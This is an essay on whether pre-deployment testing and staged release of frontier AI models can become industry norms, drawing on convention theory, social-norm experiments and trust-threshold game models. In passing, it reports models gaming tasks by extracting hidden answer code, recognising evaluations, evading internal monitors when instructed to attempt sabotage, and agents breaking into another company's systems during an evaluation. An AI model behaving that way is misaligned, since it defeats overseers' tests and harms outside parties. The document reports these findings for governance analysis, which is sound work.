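# Whether pre-deployment testing and staged release can become shared norms among AI developers

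## The two practices and where they came from

Pre-deployment testing and staged release are two precautions AI companies take when releasing a new model. Pre-deployment testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities and failures before people outside the company can use it. Staged release means making the model available in steps and deciding before each step whether to continue. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, use both, though unevenly. California and the European Union require developers to document how they manage risk. But Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that governments have mostly enforced disclosure and left the technical measures to the companies.

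A developer's caution depends partly on what it expects of its rivals. A company that tests for a month while a competitor ships at once may lose customers, but that risk is smaller if it expects every competitor to test. Testing and staged release become norms when each developer follows them because it expects the others to. Whether that can happen depends first on what the practices involve and what developers give up by following them.

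### Testing before release

The developer's own staff do much of the testing. They run automated assessments, ask specialists to try to get harmful help from the model (red-teaming), and sometimes hold uplift trials, which compare people working with and without the model's help. In-house testers can see everything, including half-trained versions, but they work for the company that wants to sell the model.

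Developers therefore bring in outside experts, but set the terms themselves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in the summer of 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" variant without the usual safeguards, and access to the model's raw written reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary METR published. Such an arrangement provides expertise the developer may lack, but it is not an independent audit.

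Governments also test models. The best-known government tester is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the science and technology ministry and gets early access by agreement with developers. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes having OpenAI's models attack a simulated company network in which nobody had planted a way in. AISI first switched off the models' cyber safeguards to find out what the models could do, rather than what ordinary users would get.

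None of these testers can certify a model as safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Sometimes tests don't produce a clear measurement either. METR tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, and found that the estimate depended heavily on how it counted the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

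A test result also settles nothing until someone has said how much ability is too much. Developers do this with capability thresholds, which are descriptions, written in advance, of what a model would have to be able to do before it needs stronger protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the wording of one. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

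- without human help, it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended real-world systems;
- given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from beginning to end.

Developers set the thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which test results call for which safeguards, or for withholding the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example. Such policies became standard among large developers after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, and Zhang describes them as nested if-then commitments. A developer might give only verified users access to a model that crosses a lower threshold, and might not release it to the public at all if it crosses a high one. Nearly all the published frameworks set thresholds for cyberattack and for chemical, biological, radiological and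 nuclear weapons. The developer writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can usually rewrite the policy.

In a system card, a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards, usually on the day of release. Cards can be long and candid, and developers can revise them after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and amended it several times within the month. It corrected health scores from a misconfigured evaluation and added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

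### One release, step by step

Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, its own staff used the model under controls that *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, describes as similar to those for outside users. Meanwhile, in-house testers measured the model's abilities. One of their biology tests, quoted at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), used 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model had to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. An outside firm, Sequitur Research, tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone.

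The best-documented part is the work of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on October 26 to several variants of the same model, with different safeguards switched on or off, and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. One surprising finding came from a test of whether an AI agent can get dangerous orders past the screening used by firms that make DNA to order. OpenAI defends against such misuse with the model's own trained refusals and with separate classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in this test, but the new one refused only 2.1%.

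With the full production safeguards on, every variant refused, so ordinary customers would not have seen the gap. SecureBio still thought the gap mattered, because an attacker may bypass the classifiers and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted users. On November 6, OpenAI supplied updated versions, including one that refused every request in the test with classifiers off. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and the model went on sale four days later.

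By then OpenAI had compared its results with the thresholds. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, it judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the lower "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Testers had found that the model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its refusals) had weakened in places, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model would refuse. They also saw more signs than before that the model could tell when it was being evaluated. This is a problem for pre-deployment testing, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

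Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that the model reached paying users of ChatGPT Work and the Codex coding tool, and outside developers, on the same day. OpenAI had tested the model at length but did not stage its release across those channels, so a developer can keep up one practice without the other.

SecureBio's finding is good evidence that outside testing can change a product before its public release. It is weaker evidence that developers will delay a release, because the repair took about a week and may not have moved the release date at all. The case doesn't show what a developer would do if a tester found a problem that took three months to fix.

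### Releasing in steps

A developer can stage a release in several ways, and often in more than one at once. It can stage by size, publishing a small and weak version of a model before the large one. It can also stage by audience. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), in June 2026 the company gave its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government, and planned general availability for the following weeks. GPT-6 Astra came out in a similar way that September. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios (2026) reported that selected organisations would get it first, and paying customers and developers "in the coming days".

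Staging by function gives everyone the model but withholds some of its abilities from most users. OpenAI reserved GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to a larger group doing defensive work. Staging by date sets a waiting period between release steps. The wait helps only if someone uses it to look for problems and has the power to stop the next step, and that person can learn much less in a few days than in a few months.

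How much a release stage protects people also depends on whether the developer can reverse it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a user, tighten a filter or shut the model down. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and Zhang points out that the developer then loses all of those options. Releasing open weights in stages, from the smallest model up, still makes some sense because the small version serves as a test, but the developer can then decide only whether to publish the next one.

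Several other practices look like staged release from outside. Under permanent restriction, only chosen users get the model and the developer has no plans to widen access. Anthropic, for example, kept its Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its cyber abilities. Under withholding, nobody outside the company gets the model. A product beta is the hardest to distinguish from staged release, because it also starts with a small group and widens. A company running a beta stops if the product crashes or nobody wants it, while a company staging a release for safety stops if early use reveals a danger. Few companies say in advance what would make them stop, so outsiders often cannot tell which practice they are seeing.

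### GPT-2

Staged release in AI goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI, then a small research laboratory in San Francisco, announced in February 2019. Trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, the model was tiny by present standards, but it could write passages that read as if a person had written them. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full one. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) quotes the reason OpenAI gave, "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The usual example was the mass production of fake news.

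At first OpenAI withheld the larger versions without promising to release them later. MIT Technology Review dates the change to May, when OpenAI began to speak of a "staged release" of larger and larger versions.

| Month (2019) | Parameters | What OpenAI did alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published the paper; held back the full model |
| May | 355 million | Adopted the term "staged release" |
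| August | 774 million | Published a model-sharing agreement and a report on publication norms |
| November | 1.5 billion | Released the full model with code and weights |

Between stages, OpenAI shared larger versions of GPT-2 with university partners, who studied how people might misuse them. In August, OpenAI said it expected to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. Because the plan was conditional, at least on paper, GPT-2 counts as a staged release rather than a slow product launch.

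Many researchers disliked it, and some dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also led research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. The complaint about reproduction had merit, because when a laboratory describes a result but withholds the model, everyone else has to take its word for both the achievement and the danger.

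The more damaging objection was that withholding GPT-2 would not work, and outsiders set out to prove it. OpenAI had described its method in enough detail for others to follow. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said that he had trained his own version at the full size and would publish it. After talking with OpenAI's staff and others, he decided against it. He explained that the issue was larger than GPT-2, because somebody would one day build something truly dangerous and the field needed accepted safety norms before then. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the full 1.5-billion-parameter size, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They argued that if two people with little experience in the area could do this, so could many others, and that defenders needed such models to learn to spot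 machine-written text.

Leahy and the Brown pair agreed on the facts but not on whether one person's restraint is worth anything when others can act. Developers have disagreed about this ever since, and far more money is now at stake.

Before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, two larger companies released bigger language models. Salesforce's, in September, was slightly bigger, and Google's, in October, was much bigger. By November, withholding GPT-2 protected almost nobody. OpenAI acknowledged that month that larger models had come out since August, and said that it had kept to its schedule to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process". It hoped that developers of more powerful models would copy the process.

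In its closing report on GPT-2, OpenAI said that people found the model's writing convincing and that others could retrain it for misuse, but that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) summarises. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

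That last finding is consistent with nearly any view of the staged release. The stages may have given people time to prepare, the model may never have been very dangerous, as the critics had said, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. A staged release that goes well doesn't show what would have happened if the model had been released all at once, so a cautious developer will find it hard to show its rivals that the caution helped.

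### What the practices cost a developer

The costs of a precaution are easier to see than the benefits. The company that takes the precaution bears the costs, while much of the benefit goes to other people.

The most obvious burden is time. SecureBio needed 18 days from first access to final report, though a developer can avoid part of that delay by testing while it prepares the launch. Dealing with the findings takes longer than testing. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. It had also paused certain training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. Some larger training runs were delayed for longer.

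Developers spend money on staff, outside testers and, above all, computing. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitored every external use in which the model operates tools, at what the system card calls "significant compute cost". Safeguards also annoy paying customers. OpenAI warned that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. A developer also forgoes revenue from other customers while only selected organisations have the model.

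Losing a lead is a different kind of drawback because its size depends on what other developers do. A three-week delay does little harm if the nearest rival is a year behind or is also waiting, but a great deal if the rival launches in the second week. OpenAI could spend nine months releasing GPT-2 in stages partly because it was not selling the model. By September 2026 it was releasing GPT-6 Astra in open competition with Anthropic, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as striving to regain the initiative.

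Disclosure also carries risks. Competitors can learn from a frank system card what the model can do, and regulators and future plaintiffs can learn what the company knew. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reported that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to attempt sabotage, a finding unlikely to help sales. Outside testing adds a security risk because people outside the company get to use an unreleased model, sometimes with its safeguards removed. Non-disclosure agreements and approval rights limit that risk, but they make what the testers publish somewhat less credible.

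A developer cannot know the full consequences of testing when it agrees to test. If the tests find nothing, it has used some weeks and some computing. If they find something serious, it must choose between a long delay and a release that its own records will later make hard to defend. A company that did not test does not face that choice, so a developer under pressure has a reason to test less thoroughly, even when the tests themselves take little time and computing.

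## Habit, convention, social norm and rule

Whether pre-deployment testing and staged release are shared norms depends on why developers follow them. Two developers may run the same tests for the same number of weeks and publish similar system cards, even though one tests because its rivals do and the other would test anyway. If a rival stopped testing, the first would have a reason to stop too, while the second would continue. Philosophers have fairly exact ways of distinguishing these reasons.

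### Lewis's conventions

The philosopher David Lewis wanted to explain how people can share a practice that they never agreed to adopt. David Hume had given the example of two men in a boat who row in time without promising each other anything. Lewis turned this idea into a definition of convention in his book *Convention* (1969), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) discusses that definition in detail.

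Take a population P whose members keep meeting the same situation S, and a regularity R in what they do there. R is a convention if five things hold in every instance of S, and if they are common knowledge in P (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on):

1. Every member of P conforms to R.
2. Each member expects all the others to do so.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
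4. As long as no more than one person fails to conform to R, everyone prefers that this person conform too.
5. Some other regularity, R′, could have done the same job. Nobody could follow both at once, and everyone would want full conformity to R′ if no more than one person were failing to follow it.

Driving on the right satisfies all five conditions. Everyone does it and expects others to, nobody wants even one driver on the left, and driving on the left would have worked equally well. Lewis changed "everyone" to "almost everyone" in his final version, since an occasional lapse does not end a convention.

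For AI, P is the few frontier developers, S is having a new model ready to sell, and R is testing the model for dangerous abilities first. Clauses 1 and 2 could soon be met, but clause 4 is much harder to satisfy. A developer has good reason to want its rivals to test, if only because testing slows them down. But it must also want to test when all the others do, which is when skipping the tests would put it furthest ahead. If it would rather skip them, general testing is not a convention in Lewis's sense, however long it lasts.

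The philosopher Seumas Miller also objects to clause 5, using the stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them take part, while each can catch a hare alone. Someone hunting hares doesn't care what the others hunt, so hunting hares cannot be the alternative convention that Lewis requires. Hunting stag therefore fails Lewis's definition, although Miller thinks it plainly could be a convention. Testing fails for a similar reason, because a developer that ships untested models has no wish for its rivals to do the same.

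The details of testing fit Lewis's account of convention better, and could easily become conventions even if testing itself never does. Developers could give outside testers two weeks or six, and could set the threshold for "High" risk at many levels. Each developer probably gains by making the same choices as the others, because customers and regulators can then compare the results.

Lewis revised his definition of convention in 1975. In the new version, as the course notes *Defining convention* summarise it, each member has a reason to conform because others conform. Under this definition, an AI developer whose reasons have nothing to do with its rivals is not taking part in a convention, even if it behaves as they do.

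Other philosophers think Lewis left something out. Margaret Gilbert points out that people who share a convention usually think they *ought* to follow it, and that a circle of friends can have a convention of sending thank-you notes even if hardly anyone still sends them. Lewis's answer to the first point was that once a convention is in force, everyone knows that the others expect and want them to conform, and anyone who doesn't will meet with reproach or distrust. Gilbert replies that this shows only that conventions tend to become norms, since rational agents could keep up a convention without ever blaming anyone for departing from it.

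### Bicchieri's social norms

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri puts the "ought" into the definition itself. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which people's interests conflict but all could gain by cooperating. A rule R is a social norm in a population if enough of its members meet two conditions. They know that R exists and applies to the situation. And they prefer to follow R on condition that they hold two beliefs about the others:

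- an empirical expectation, the belief that enough people follow R;
- a normative expectation, the belief that enough people think they ought to follow R.

Bicchieri allows that this is enough for some people, while others must also believe that those around them want them to conform and may punish them if they don't.

A developer that follows a social norm of testing would rather test than ship at once, as long as it believes that its rivals test and think it should too. If it loses either belief, it would rather ship. Because this preference is conditional, the norm is more fragile than it looks from outside.

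Bicchieri deliberately leaves "enough" vague, because people differ in how many others must conform before they do. In a small group, she expects nearly every member to be a conditional follower. There are very few frontier developers, so even one that skips its tests is a large share of the group (a fifth, if there are five).

On this account a norm can exist without anyone following it, unlike a convention, which consists partly in people conforming. Bicchieri's example comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving when he lived among them. They recognised a duty to return favours but tried hard to avoid incurring it. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help, and hunted alone to avoid meeting anyone they would have to share with. A developer could similarly avoid a rule about new models by calling a new model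 a minor update.

Bicchieri's definition can apply to companies, even though they don't have beliefs in quite the way that people do and a decision to launch may come out of a dozen meetings. She offers it as a "rational reconstruction", which has to predict how behaviour changes when expectations change but need not describe what anyone thinks. A company can therefore fit the definition if its decision would have been different had its executives expected something else of their rivals.

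People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter out of habit. Bicchieri expects them to go on doing so, but none of them wears a coat because the others do. The state sets out legal duties explicitly and attaches formal penalties to them. According to Bicchieri's *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), social norms rely instead on informal penalties such as gossip, shaming and blacklisting. The table applies these distinctions to testing, and adds promises and one-sided policies, such as a safety framework that a company adopts on its own.

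| Kind of practice | Why the developer tests | What follows if its rivals stop |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | It has reasons of its own | It carries on |
| One-sided policy | It has decided to and said so | It carries on until it rewrites the policy |
| Promise | It has given its word | It still owes the tests, unless the promise was conditional |
| Legal duty | The state can punish it | It still has to test |
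| Convention | Testing suits it best while the others test | Its reason to test disappears |
| Social norm | It believes that the others test and think it should | It would rather stop |

### Four hard cases

Suppose five developers all test their models before deployment, each for its own reasons. One fears lawsuits, another wants to sell to banks, and the founders of a third worry about biological weapons. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, warn against inferring a norm from this kind of uniformity. Their subject is child marriage. If every father in a village marries his daughters off early because the dowry is smaller, the village has a common practice but not a norm.

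They suggest asking what people do, what they gain by it, how many others they think do it, whether they think it right, and how many others they think would call it right. Even complete answers may not show why people act as they do, because one person can have several motives at once. The decisive test is to change people's expectations and see whether their behaviour changes too. The five developers' behaviour wouldn't change. This makes their practice of testing models robust in one way, since the others would continue if one stopped. But any of them could also lose its own reasons for testing, and the others would have no grounds to complain if it stopped.

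Developers that publish system cards only because a law requires it are following a legal duty rather than a social norm, and would stop if the legislature repealed the law. In practice, laws and norms often develop together. Reckless drivers face fines, but other people also blame them, and Bicchieri thinks that conventions tend to become social norms when breaking them harms others. A developer that publishes more than the law requires, or publishes where no law applies, must have some other motive, which might be a social norm or a wish to advertise.

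A developer that would test even if no one else did isn't following a social norm, because its preference is unconditional. Bicchieri treats such commitments as moral or personal rules, which differ from social norms in the excuses people accept for breaking them. "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm, but a soldier can't excuse murdering prisoners by saying that the whole unit did it. If every developer were committed to testing regardless of what the others did, the whole industry would test without needing or having a social norm.

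Such a developer is hard to identify while its rivals are also testing. Bicchieri proposes an experiment for the equivalent problem among individuals. The experimenter tells people who cooperate when they expect others to that the other player will do the opposite of whatever they choose, so they can only cheat or let themselves be cheated. Someone who acts from benevolence should accept being cheated if the loss is modest, while someone who was only following a norm has no reason to. News that a rival is about to ship without testing puts a developer in much the same position. Its choice may also change with time, since Bicchieri admits that even moral commitments can give way when everyone around is breaking them.

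The last case is a practice that every developer endorses but none follows when it requires a sacrifice. Lewis would not call this a convention, because nobody conforms in those cases. Whether Bicchieri would call it a norm depends on why developers fail to follow it. If they would make the sacrifice once they believed that their rivals would too, a norm exists that nobody is following, and better information about their rivals could lead them to follow it. If they would skip the tests even then, their endorsement is insincere and there is no norm.

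People do misjudge each other in this way. When researchers interviewed landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s, all of them were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Developers might underestimate each other just as badly. They might also overestimate each other, because outsiders see little of what happens during testing. Bicchieri suspects that norms about private conduct can long outlive their support, then collapse quickly once people learn how many have been breaking them.

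### How to recognise a norm

Researchers can measure expectations directly when they have enough people to study. Bicchieri and colleagues describe an experiment by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez in which one player had ten dollars to divide with another. The first player could split the money evenly, keep eight dollars, or let a coin flip decide between the two. The second player could reject the result, leaving both with nothing. Of the first players, 44% chose the even split, 44% chose the coin flip, and 12% chose to keep eight dollars.

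The researchers paid the players making the offers to guess how many of the recipients thought each option fair. On average, they guessed that 79% would approve of the coin flip, but only 52% did. Players who expected more approval were more likely to flip the coin, even though their guesses were, on average, much too high.

Frontier developers are too few for such an experiment, and their executives have every reason to give the respectable answer to a survey. Outsiders have to go by what the companies do. The definitions suggest five signs that a norm exists:

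- Developers keep the practice when it costs them something and no law compels them.
- They plan on their rivals keeping it, for example by accepting a delay that they would refuse if they expected a rival to ship.
- They relax it when they learn that a rival has done so.
- A developer that departs from it offers a justification, and does not treat the matter as its own business.
- Other developers blame the one that departs, and outsiders think the blame fair.

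The last two signs separate a social norm from a convention or a habit. People resent someone who breaks a norm, but they are merely surprised by someone who breaks a habit, such as wearing a coat in a Pittsburgh winter. Bicchieri argues that people who feel they must justify themselves have already accepted that others were entitled to expect something of them. However, a company may justify itself only to protect its public image, so a justification alone is weak evidence of a norm.

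Compliance that requires little of a developer is weak evidence of a norm because it fits every explanation. OpenAI's one-week repair of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's findings, for example, is consistent with a norm, a habit or commercial sense. Relaxing after a rival relaxes is stronger evidence because it distinguishes developers that comply only if others do from those with their own reasons. The clearest evidence of a norm may therefore come when the norm is breaking down. Even then, a developer looking for an excuse to stop would also relax after a rival did.

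### How conventions change

A convention is hard for one person to abandon, because whoever moves first loses the benefit of doing what the others do. Bicchieri and colleagues conclude that everyone whose behaviour and opinions matter to the people concerned has to change together, so reformers cannot rely on starting with a few people and expanding gradually. Critical mass theorists, by contrast, think that a committed minority can get everyone else to change once it is large enough. Before 2018, their estimates of the size needed ranged from 10% to 40% of the population.

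Centola, Becker and colleagues tested this idea in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, which both partners then named. If the names matched, both earned money, and if not, both lost some. Participants saw only their own choices and their partner's, and did not know how large the group was.

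Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates, who used the same alternative name in every round whatever their partners did. The ten groups formed five pairs, each with one group where the confederates were a minority of less than 25% and one where they were a minority of at least 25%.

| Confederates' share of the group | Outcome among the other participants |
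|---|---|
| Below 25% | On average 6% were using the new name in the final round |
| 25% to 27% | Between 72% and 100% took it up |
| 31% | All took it up |

The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The jump is abrupt because of how people learn. In the researchers' model, each person remembers about the last 12 encounters and uses whichever name would have matched most of them. Suppose 15% of a group push the new name and everyone else keeps the old one. The chance that a given person has met the new name in most of their last 12 encounters is then about 1 in 1,500. With a minority of 25%, it is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so above a certain point, but not below it, people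 switch to the new name faster than they switch back. In the groups with smaller minorities, some people switched, but all of them eventually switched back.

Centola and colleagues say that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their model, it rises as people's memories get longer, but stays well below half. When they gave the simulated participants a bias towards the established name, slightly larger minorities could still overturn it.

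There are stronger reasons to doubt that the result carries over to testing. In the experiment, one name for a face was as good as another and nobody could profit by using the wrong one, whereas a developer can profit by skipping its tests, perhaps most of all when its rivals are busy with theirs. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* makes the same distinction. Seeing what others do may be enough when people only need to coordinate. But when cooperating means giving something up, seeing others cooperate can tempt people to free-ride, and they also need to believe that others think they ought to cooperate. If so, as testing spreads through an industry, the last developer could find it more attractive to hold out.

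Centola's confederates also lost nothing by persisting. *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* reports an experiment in which players who stayed with the existing norm received 100 points, and a player who was alone in joining the new one received 20. A developer that tests for three months while nobody else does is much more like that player than like a confederate.

A threshold near 25% is also hard to apply to a small group of developers. If there are five, one is 20% of the population and two are 40%, so the threshold falls between them. Developers differ in size too, and the largest may influence the others far more than the smallest does.

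Unlike the people naming faces, developers know who their rivals are, can watch what they release, and can explain their own decisions in public, which makes it easier for testing to become a norm. They may also share a fear of disaster. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* describes a 30-day study of groups that faced a possible collective loss. Higher risk produced stronger norms of cooperation that held up better when the risk later changed. This effect may be weaker among developers, who disagree about how great the risk from AI is.

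Penalties for nonconformity can keep a bad practice in place as easily as a good one. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups whose members gradually came to prefer a different norm from the one in force. For 96% of the groups, a model based on individual thresholds correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When participants chose the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, and norms that had become harmful survived. An industry used to shipping quickly might punish its first cautious member in the same way if investors and customers treated delay as a sign of weakness.

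A committed minority can also overturn a convention that was worth keeping. The names that Centola's confederates spread were no better than the ones they replaced. If two of five developers persisted in shipping untested models, the other three would face the same kind of pressure as Centola's participants. They would also save time and money by skipping tests, so ending a testing practice may take a smaller minority than starting one.

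## When it pays to test if others do

A developer that prefers to test when its rivals test must still judge how likely they are to do so. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, use a simple game in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* to work out what would make a company cooperate. Their game covers responsible development in general, which includes testing a system and being willing to delay it, but it applies equally well to testing alone. In the testing version, two developers each have a new model, and each either tests it properly or skips the tests. The letters give the value of each outcome to the developer making the choice.

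| | The rival tests | The rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tests | a | b |
| The developer skips | c | d |

These values cover everything the developer cares about, including revenue, reputation and the risk of lawsuits. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They don't believe companies are really like this. But other motives nearly always favour caution, so the assumption gives something close to a worst case.

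### The trust threshold

Let p be the probability, in the developer's own estimation, that the rival will test. It pays to test if the average result of testing is better than the average result of skipping:

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Rearranging gives p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b). The left side is what the developer gains by testing if the rival tests too, weighted by the chance of that. The right side is what it loses by testing if the rival skips. Suppose that a is greater than c and d is greater than b, so that each developer does best by doing what the other does. Testing then pays whenever p is above

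p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

This is the trust threshold, the lowest probability that the rival will cooperate at which cooperating is worthwhile. With a = 10, b = 2, c = 9 and d = 4, a developer that tests gains 1 point compared with skipping if its rival tests and loses 2 if its rival skips, so p* is 2/3. If it thinks the rival is 80% likely to test, testing averages 8.4 points and skipping averages 8. At 50%, testing averages 6 and skipping averages 6.5.

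With these numbers, the game is a stag hunt. Both developers get their best result if both test, but a developer that doubts its rival will test has good reason to skip testing itself. Each developer's payoffs determine how confident it must be that the other will test, and both will test only if each is above its own threshold.

### Five factors

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is a change in p, and each of the other four is a change in one payoff.

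| Factor | Change in the game | How it might come about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | The developer learns that its rival has hired outside testers |
| Shared upside | a rises | Customers buy more from an industry that they trust |
| Low exposure | b rises | A developer that tests alone loses fewer customers |
| Low advantage | c falls | Large customers refuse to buy untested models |
| Shared downside | d falls | Developers expect harsh regulation if nobody tests |

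In the example, a one-point change in any of the four payoffs, in the direction shown, lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short companion to the paper, gives examples from other industries. A company that makes non-standard USB connectors gains little, because they won't fit most devices (low advantage). To sell in the European Union, electronics makers had to stop using lead solder, so those that complied risked little if a competitor didn't (low exposure). After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators created a body to evaluate one another's plants, because a failure at one plant harms all the operators (shared downside).

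Only the nuclear example is much like AI testing. An untested model works with customers' software as well as a tested one does, so AI testing has no equivalent of the connector that doesn't fit. In the solder example, the law protected the companies that complied. The nuclear operators organised themselves, but only after an accident.

Fear of a shared disaster changes more than d. Suppose that each untested model, whoever releases it, adds a risk that takes 1 point from each developer. Then b and c each fall by 1 and d falls by 2, which lowers the threshold in the example from 2/3 to 1/3. If each untested model takes more than 2 points, a developer should test even when it is sure that its rival won't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a formal model of how fast two firms choose to develop AI, with a similar pattern in which only racing is stable at low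 risk and only restraint is stable at high risk. But fear lowers a developer's threshold only if the developer believes that its own tests reduce the risk. If it thinks the danger comes entirely from its rival's models, b and d fall by the same amount and the threshold doesn't change.

Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If a developer's customers begin to insist on tests, its rival has more reason to expect the developer to test, and so more reason to test too. Askell and colleagues point out that trust can also fall, since a developer that visibly loses confidence in its rival gives the rival reason to lose confidence too.

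### More than one rival

With several rivals, p is the probability that enough of them test. Suppose there are five developers, and a single untested release spoils the benefit of testing for the other four. Each developer needs to be more than 2/3 sure that all four rivals will test. If the rivals decide independently, each must be just over 90% likely to test, since 0.9 to the fourth power is about 0.66. If each were 80% likely to test, the chance that all four did would be only 41%.

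Both assumptions may be too pessimistic. Developers respond to many of the same events, such as a new law or a frightening accident, and if the rivals always made the same choice, a 67% chance of each one testing would be enough. One untested release also may not remove all the value of testing, especially if it comes from the smallest company. If testing kept its full value when one of the four rivals skipped it, each would need to be only about 71% likely to test.

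*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic economics experiments on how people behave when one person's low effort can hurt the whole group. Crawford (1991) describes the design in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*. In each round, every player chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own effort. The players then learned the lowest choice.

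Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Nobody could gain by undercutting the others, since a player who dropped to 6 while everyone else chose 7 would earn $1.20. But a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

| Condition | What the players did |
|---|---|
| Groups of 14 to 16 | 72% were at the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| Same groups, with effort free | 84% chose the highest effort at once, and 96% by the fifth round |
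| Same groups, with the cost restored | 84% were at the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Pairs with the same partner throughout | 90% were at the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Pairs with a new partner each round | No clear trend |

The players evidently understood the game, because nearly all of them chose the highest effort once doing so carried no penalty if others chose less. Crawford attributes the collapse in the large groups to the players' uncertainty about one another. For a player choosing only between 7 and 1, the trust threshold is 1/2, which means being 50% sure of one partner in a pair but about 95% sure of each of the other 15 players in a group of 16.

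There are far fewer frontier developers than that, but adding even a few players can make coordination harder. Di Girolamo (2015) ran a ten-round version with groups of three and six, and the groups of three coordinated more easily. Like the pairs who kept their partners, developers also face the same rivals release after release. A player with a fixed partner can choose a high effort for a round or two, at some cost, to persuade the partner to follow.

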